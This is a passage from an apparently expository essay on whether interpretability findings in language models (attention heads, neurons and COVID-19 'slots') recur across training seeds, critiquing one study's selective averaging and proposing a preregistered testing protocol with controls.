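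stability(h) = average over the other runs of [highest s(h,h′) among the heads h′ in the same layer]

They trained 26 model designs. All but two had 2, 4 or 8 layers, and they trained each of these 50 times with different seeds. The other two were 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small, with 5 runs each. The measurements used 100 short prompts.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The drop was greater in the larger models. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches still came from a similar depth.

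Heads in the early and late layers resemble one another within a single model, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer do nearly the same thing, any of them will have a close match in another run. Some of the measured stability outside the middle layers could therefore come from redundancy.

The measure also has no equivalent of Gurnee and colleagues' random mixtures, so it is unclear how high unrelated heads would score. For example, one head might put all its weight on the previous token and another all its weight on the first token of the text. Both heads attend to the first token at the first two positions, and they attend to different tokens at every later position. For a text of n tokens, their cosine is therefore 2/n, which is 0.40 for 5 tokens but only 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply as they lengthened their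 prompts from 5 to 50 words, and attributed this to greater variation in how tokens interact. Part of the drop could be because short prompts make different heads' attention patterns more similar.

The training procedure also affected how reliably heads recurred. In nearly every design, layers whose heads had larger query weights (the weights that help determine where a head attends) tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues compared two standard training procedures, Adam and AdamW. AdamW adds *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay made heads considerably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without neurons, while leaving perplexity almost unchanged.

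The residual stream was more stable than the heads that feed into it. Bali and colleagues measured its stability with a different method, which calculates how similar a model's internal vectors are for each pair of prompts and then compares these similarities between models. Scores from the two methods aren't on the same scale, but the result fits with Gurnee and colleagues' low count of universal neurons, because models can form similar combined representations from parts that don't match individually.

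Bali and colleagues also zeroed each head in turn and compared the rise in perplexity with the head's stability. The relationship was weak and noisy within each layer, but unstable heads generally mattered more in later layers than in earlier ones. A head that fails to recur may therefore still be important to its own model.

Sparse autoencoders complicate the question, because the model and the autoencoder each have a seed. Paulo and Belrose found differences between features when they changed only the autoencoder's seed. Testing whether a "New Zealand" feature recurs in newly trained models would require training several autoencoders on each model. With only one autoencoder per model, a missing feature could be due to either seed.

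### The COVID-19 slot in three models

Yordanov and colleagues trained two more Prototype Transformers with new seeds, 124 and 325, and compared slots by reading the passages that most strongly activated each one, not by correlation. In every model they found a slot that responded most to terms related to the pandemic. It was slot 14 of layer 1 in the original model, slot 29 of layer 7 with seed 124, and slot 31 of layer 6 with seed 325. They conclude that the design robustly produces such slots.

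Slots with the same label could have different functions, because they appear at different depths. They range from layer 1 to layer 7 of a 12-layer model (counting from 0), whereas matching neurons and heads in ordinary transformers usually lie at similar depths. A slot in layer 1 works with vectors that still mostly reflect individual words, so it may do little more than respond to "covid" and similar tokens. A slot in layer 6 or 7 can use much more of the context.

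To test those functions, Yordanov and colleagues wrote 21 sentences about COVID-19 and measured the probability of the word "COVID" before and after disrupting the slot. They disrupted it by giving its prototype new random values, by masking its write gate and by masking its read gate. They excluded cases where the model originally gave "COVID" a probability below 1%, which left 41 of the 63 sentence-model combinations. Below, the counts and averages are calculated from the individual results they published, and all percentages are relative changes.

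| | Original model | Seed 124 | Seed 325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences scored | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| "COVID" less likely with write gate masked | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| "COVID" more likely with write gate masked | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Range, write gate masked | −1.72% to +2.26% | −8.36% to +2.02% | −21.97% to +27.32% |
| Average, write gate masked | +0.16% | −0.63% | −0.13% |
| Average, new random prototype | +0.14% | −0.78% | +3.06% |
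| Average, read gate masked | +0.00% | +0.03% | +1.71% |

If the models used these slots to predict "COVID", masking them should usually lower the word's probability. Across all 41 results for the write gate, the probability fell 20 times, rose 20 times and stayed the same once. The average change was −0.22%.

The paper's summary gives an average of −4.52%. The difference arises because Yordanov and colleagues, as they state above the summary table, averaged only the most negative of the three models' results for each sentence. In a sentence about the World Health Organization, for example, masking changed the probability by −1.72%, +0.05% and +12.96%, and only the −1.72% entered the average. Keeping the most positive result for each sentence instead would give +2.46%. Selecting the lowest result produces a negative average even from pure noise. If three effects are drawn independently from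 a normal distribution centred on zero, the lowest is on average about 0.85 standard deviations below zero.

The models also differ on individual sentences. Eleven sentences have a result from all three models, and masking the write gate moved the probability in the same direction in all three for only one of those sentences.

In the seed-124 model, nearly all of the average effect comes from one sentence, which begins "covid 19 lambda variant". Masking lowered the probability of "COVID" in that sentence from 48.7% to 44.6%. Without this sentence, the model's average would be −0.04%. It is the only one of the 21 sentences that mentions the disease twice, and the high starting probability suggests that the test concerned the second mention. A slot stores earlier tokens, so here it can store the word "covid" and make a repetition more likely. In the other sentences it can store only related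 words such as "outbreak". The seed-124 slot may therefore help the model repeat an earlier word, an effect that the other sentences were poorly suited to detect. The other two models don't support this explanation, because masking made the repeated word slightly more likely in the original model and 6.3% more likely in the seed-325 model.

The seed-325 slot has the largest effects, but they depend on how the researchers disrupted it. One operation lowered the probability by 21.97% for a sentence about rehabilitation programmes, the largest drop in the experiment. For the same sentence, masking the read gate raised the probability by 3.98%, and giving the prototype new random values raised it by 3.93%. All three operations changed the probability in the same direction in only 5 of this model's 16 sentences.

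That disagreement is puzzling because Yordanov and colleagues describe masking either gate as equivalent to removing the whole channel. If so, masking the write gate and masking the read gate should have the same effect. At least one of the masks must do something else as well, such as changing how the model uses the remaining slots.

### Why the effects vary

In separate experiments on gender, Yordanov and colleagues masked a slot that responds to "female". They acknowledge that the COVID-19 effects vary more than the effects in those experiments, and that slots with the same label may work differently in different models. They attribute the variation partly to COVID-19 having no opposite, whereas for gender they could compare a "female" slot with a "male" one. They consider it more important that a slot for the topic appeared each time.

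A missing opposite doesn't explain much of the variation. The gender experiments also measured the change in the probability of a single word, "women" or "girls". The "male" slot provided additional evidence for comparison, but it couldn't make the effects of masking the "female" slot more regular. New Zealand has no opposite either, and disrupting its slot with new random values lowered the probability of "Zealand" in all four test sentences, by between 1% and 21%.

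A simpler explanation is that the original model's COVID-19 slot has little influence on the word. Yordanov and colleagues didn't test a control slot for COVID-19, but they did for gender. Masking that control's write gate changed the probabilities of "women" and "girls" by between −0.46% and +2.30%. The changes for the COVID-19 slot, from −1.72% to +2.26%, are not much larger. The comparison is rough because the words and layers differ, but masking almost any slot may produce effects of this size.

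The slots may also be redundant. If several take in disease-related words, the effect of masking one could depend on how much of that information the others held in each sentence.

Lakretz and colleagues found the gender units in their recurrent networks by the units' effect on the task, and removing those units did similar damage in all 20 networks. By contrast, COVID-19 slots with a similar label recurred, but their effect was not consistent.

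### How easily a match arises by chance

Finding a slot with the right label in every model would be impressive if such slots were rare, but each model has 384 places to look. Suppose each slot has a 1% chance of looking like a COVID-19 slot for reasons that have nothing to do with the design reserving one for the topic. If the slots are independent, the probability that at least one of them does is

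1 − 0.99³⁸⁴ ≈ 98%

and all three models would have one about 94% of the time.

The 1% is an assumption, but it isn't far-fetched. It would hold if the training text had 100 equally common topics and chance determined which one each slot's strongest passages were about. The average model would then have almost four COVID-19 slots. Slots in the same layer compete for tokens, so they aren't independent, but that doesn't change the average. Each COVID-19 slot would respond to the topic, but finding one wouldn't show that training reliably produces it.

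If each slot had a 0.1% chance of matching by accident, 32% of models would contain a match, and three models in a row would do so only about 3% of the time. Three matches would therefore be good evidence under a strict matching rule but nearly inevitable under a lenient one. Yordanov and colleagues identified the slots by inspecting each slot's top passages, and don't report a numerical rule or how many slots in each model came close to matching.

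If researchers choose a concept because one model has a slot for it, that model can't count as a successful replication, which leaves only the two new models as independent tests. Even if only 22% of all possible training runs produced a COVID-19 slot, two new runs would both have one about 5% of the time.

### A protocol for testing recurrence

A stronger test would begin with a list of perhaps 20 concepts, fixed before anyone inspects the new models. The list should include common and rare topics, and some for which the original model has no obvious slot. Researchers would also decide in advance what counts as a match. They might require a slot's write weights to distinguish unseen sentences about COVID-19 from similar sentences about other diseases at least 90% of the time. Yordanov and colleagues end by describing their slots as holding "pandemic- or disease-related knowledge", which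 is broader than COVID-19. A slot that responded equally to malaria would fit that description but fail the 90% rule.

To supplement the labels, researchers could use Gurnee and colleagues' method, running the same text through two models and correlating the write weights of every slot in one with those of every slot in the other. With 384 slots per model, there are 147,456 pairs to compare, whereas two GPT-2 medium models have almost 10 billion pairs of neurons. High correlations among the three COVID-19 slots would show that they respond to the same words, which a shared label can't establish.

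Researchers can measure how often matches occur by chance. They could assemble 100 groups of unrelated sentences and apply the matching rule to each group as if it were a concept. If a model has a "matching" slot for 30 of the 100, the rule is too lenient. They could also run the same search on untrained models and count the matches.

A slot has to be tested on sentences that weren't used to find it. Yordanov and colleagues' gender experiment included the passage that had activated the "female" slot most strongly. Masking the write gate lowered the probability of "women" by 16.6% in that passage, but changed it by an average of +0.2% in the other four contexts they scored for "women". For "girls", the probability fell by 10.7% in the original passage and by an average of 1.0% in the other six contexts. The slot may matter mainly in unusual passages like the original one, but a test that includes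 the passage used to find the slot can't establish that.

New sentences should also test whether the label is right. Rivière and Trott (2025) do this well in *Start Making Sense(s)*. They looked for attention heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In their original sentences, the clue always came immediately before the ambiguous word, so a head that simply attended to the previous token would have looked like a disambiguating head. They therefore measured how strongly each head attended to previous tokens in general, inserted phrases such as "kind of" after the clue, and used verbs instead of adjectives as clues.

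In a model with 14 million parameters, the heads depended heavily on the clue's position and part of speech. Several heads in a model with 410 million parameters depended much less on either. Rivière and Trott ablated the heads they had identified, which made both models worse at the task, particularly the smaller one. They also corrected their statistics for the number of heads they had searched, and used all of the smaller model's available seeds to repeat their analysis of how its heads develop.

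For a COVID-19 slot, similar variations would include sentences about influenza, other terms that end in "-19", and descriptions of the pandemic that never name the disease. Some sentences should also mention COVID-19 earlier and others should not, so that researchers can tell whether the model is repeating the word or inferring it.

In each model, researchers would then ablate the matched slot and at least 19 control slots with similar total write weights, taken from the same layer where possible. They would publish the signed effect for every sentence and every seed, and average all the effects using the same rule. If masking the read gate and masking the write gate produce different results, they would report both.

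The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. For the effect of ablation, the natural unit of analysis is the model, since testing 16 sentences on one model doesn't show what another seed would produce. If the average effect were equally likely to be positive or negative, it would be negative in five out of five models about 3% of the time. A study of ten concepts would need a negative effect in eight out of eight models for each concept, because testing more concepts gives more chances for such a result to arise by luck.

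When a slot recurs under every seed tested, the lowest true recurrence rate reasonably compatible with that result is the rate that would produce it 5% of the time.

| New models with a matching slot | Lowest compatible recurrence rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 22% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |

These rates assume that the matching rule makes no mistakes, so they are informative only if few of the matches are due to chance.

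Twenty training runs would be feasible for a model of this size. Yordanov and colleagues trained on 250 million tokens ten times over, for a total of 2.5 billion. Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 models, mostly on 2 billion tokens each, and published the weights.
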